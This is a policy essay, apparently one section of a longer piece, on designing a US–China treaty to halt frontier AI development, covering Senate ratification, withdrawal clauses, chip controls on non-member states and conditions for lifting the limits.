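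Chip sales could be part of a bargain, though perhaps a smaller part than supporters of a treaty hope. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. But according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, China has placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. Since China wants to stop depending on American chips, a promise of more of them won't give it much reason to join.

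Some legislators want to go much further than their governments. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Bills in Britain and the United States would impose such a ban, and speakers at the UN called for international action in September. Even if passed, the bills wouldn't give another country the right to order a stop. As of late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly promised to halt a model or admit a foreign inspector.

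### American approval and a later president

Under the US Constitution, a president who wanted to join the treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had been the first country to sign it.

The president could instead conclude an executive agreement. This binds the United States internationally as a treaty does, but it needs only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress or, in some cases, only the president's authority. Congress approved Richard Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles in this way. Acting without Congress would be risky for an AI agreement that limited military systems. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American armed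 forces or armaments except by treaty or with authorisation from Congress.

A president's signature also wouldn't give officials the power to shut down a private data centre. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts because the judgment had no force in domestic law, even though the United States had a treaty duty to comply. A stop order from an AI treaty body could be unenforceable for the same reason. Congress should pass a statute giving officials this power before the treaty takes effect, whichever route the president chooses.

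Senate consent doesn't keep a later president in a treaty. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left a treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019. The Senate had approved both treaties, but neither president asked for its consent to leave. Executive agreements can be even less stable. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without a Senate vote. The United States left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

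Congress could try to make it harder for the United States to leave the treaty. A December 2023 law forbids the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it. China has no comparable obstacle. The Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies important treaties, but it would be very unlikely to stop the Communist Party's leaders from leaving one. Since either country might change its mind, the safest approach is to carry out the treaty in matching steps, for example by sealing equal amounts of computing capacity at the same time, so that neither has given up much more than the other if the agreement fails.

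### States that stay out

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, the team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. The coalition would control the suppliers of chip-printing machines, finished chips and the specialised memory that AI chips need. That memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Members would also stop outsiders from training models remotely on members' chips, and the chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

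Under the proposal, states that joined would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with monitoring costs. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out and restrict their purchases of raw materials for making chips. Most countries with many AI chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so these benefits and penalties could persuade many of them to join.

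An export ban would have less effect on a government that needed only a modest number of chips. A thousand H100s running for a year could do about 31 times the computation of the largest training run the MIRI draft allows, and neither an export ban nor ordinary wear would stop them within that year. If training methods improved threefold a year, after three years the same cluster could achieve in a year what would have taken over 800 times the permitted computation at the start. The research ban is meant to slow this improvement, but states outside the treaty could continue the research. The MIRI team admits that these states' progress might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take many years for a state with little computing capacity.

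Researchers can move more easily than chip factories, and the team worries that even a few leading ones could make an outside programme much more capable by joining it. Its draft makes it illegal for people from member states to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and the team says researchers who break this rule should risk arrest. The threat of arrest would deter researchers who hope to return home but would have little effect on those who don't. The team would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which seems a more promising way to keep them.

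The team wants membership at least as wide as that of the NPT. About 190 states belong to the NPT, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. The team cites the severe sanctions on North Korea as an example of how other countries can respond to a state that leaves, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states much lower than it would otherwise be, which is a good result for nuclear weapons. But if, as the team believes, a single careless superintelligence project could endanger everyone, three or four exceptions would be too many.

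Controlling chips could still delay AI projects, especially the largest ones. Negotiators should concentrate first on countries that have many chips or make parts for them. A coalition without China would be much weaker, because China could supply outsiders as well as itself.

### How a state may leave

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state has no right to withdraw from a treaty without a withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Most arms-control treaties have such a clause, partly because governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave.

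Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares several of these clauses and proposes one for AI. Adding the Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft gives a wide range:

| Agreement | Notice before leaving | What the leaving state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | State the extraordinary events that justify leaving |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same |
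| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Leave only because of extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | State the extraordinary events that justify leaving |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | Nothing further |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Help put its chip clusters beyond use |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

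The extraordinary events must threaten the country's "supreme interests", but the state that wants to leave decides for itself whether they do. Other governments can call its reasons false, as many did when North Korea left the NPT, but they have little chance of keeping it in the treaty.

Article XV of the MIRI draft limits what a state could do after leaving the treaty. The version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It requires a departing state to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places that the treaty's agency approves, or to make them permanently inoperable. The agency uses the 12 months before the state leaves to certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI afterwards. The draft also keeps the threat of force against a state that has left, though this would be as legally doubtful as threatening any other non-party.

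Giving up the chips matters far more than the length of the notice, because a country that left with a large working cluster could exceed the draft's training limit in little more than a day. If it refused to surrender its chips during the notice period, it would break a treaty that still bound it, and the other parties could respond with sanctions or countermeasures.

The United States or China would probably refuse anyway if it were leaving in order to race. The clause could also discourage states from joining, because a government that later changed its mind would lose billions of dollars of equipment. A milder clause might work better for countries that import their chips. American nuclear cooperation agreements usually give the United States the right to demand the return of material and equipment it supplied if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. An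 AI treaty could likewise require a leaving state to return the chips it bought as a member, with payment for their remaining value, and to keep its other large clusters under seal until the notice period ended. Because the state would keep some of its property, it would be more able to race than under the stricter clause.

Finke proposes a much shorter notice period because he has a different danger in mind. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a large training run and starts building a data centre, and the members need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether. Four months may be long enough for a member worried about an outsider,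 but it gives the remaining members very little time to respond if the leaving state is the danger.

### When the limits should end

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose might have to last decades, but not forever. Ending it is a much bigger decision than restarting one halted site, because it would allow large training runs everywhere. None of the older treaties in Finke's survey specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved, so drafters of an AI treaty have little to copy.

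Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits mainly by whether they would track how dangerous AI actually is. He also considers whether states could verify that the conditions had been met, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties have used similar ones. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents, but AI may be no safer by then. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last years preparing for a race.

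A long period without AI accidents would be encouraging, but it would reveal little about the more powerful models that the treaty had kept anyone from training. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also deliberately cause an incident. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the limits include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and an internationally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Finke doubts that states would easily agree to such a project, because it could become more powerful than any one of them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part in the project, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

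Tests of AI safety address the question more directly, but a developer can pass a test without having solved the problem. Finke describes one trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten tasks, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the test to the public. A treaty that used tests should therefore require that outsiders be allowed to attempt them openly over a long period.

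Since nobody can yet write a satisfactory condition, Finke recommends starting with the limits and settling the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Once they agreed on conditions and met them, they would raise the computation limit in steps.

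This is a sensible way to begin despite disagreement about the science, but it favours whichever state wants to race. A government could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse an extension and be free of the limits without withdrawing. The New START nuclear treaty shows the danger of a fixed end, since it allowed only one extension of up to five years and its limits expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace them. The NPT also began with a fixed term of 25 years, but a majority of its parties could extend it indefinitely, and they did so in 1995.

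An AI treaty could keep Finke's five-year deadline for proposing conditions but leave the limits in force until the parties voted to relax them. That vote shouldn't require unanimity, or one fearful government could prolong the halt indefinitely. If relaxing the limits required a large majority that included both the United States and China, either country could still keep them in place, but neither could end them alone without formally leaving the treaty.
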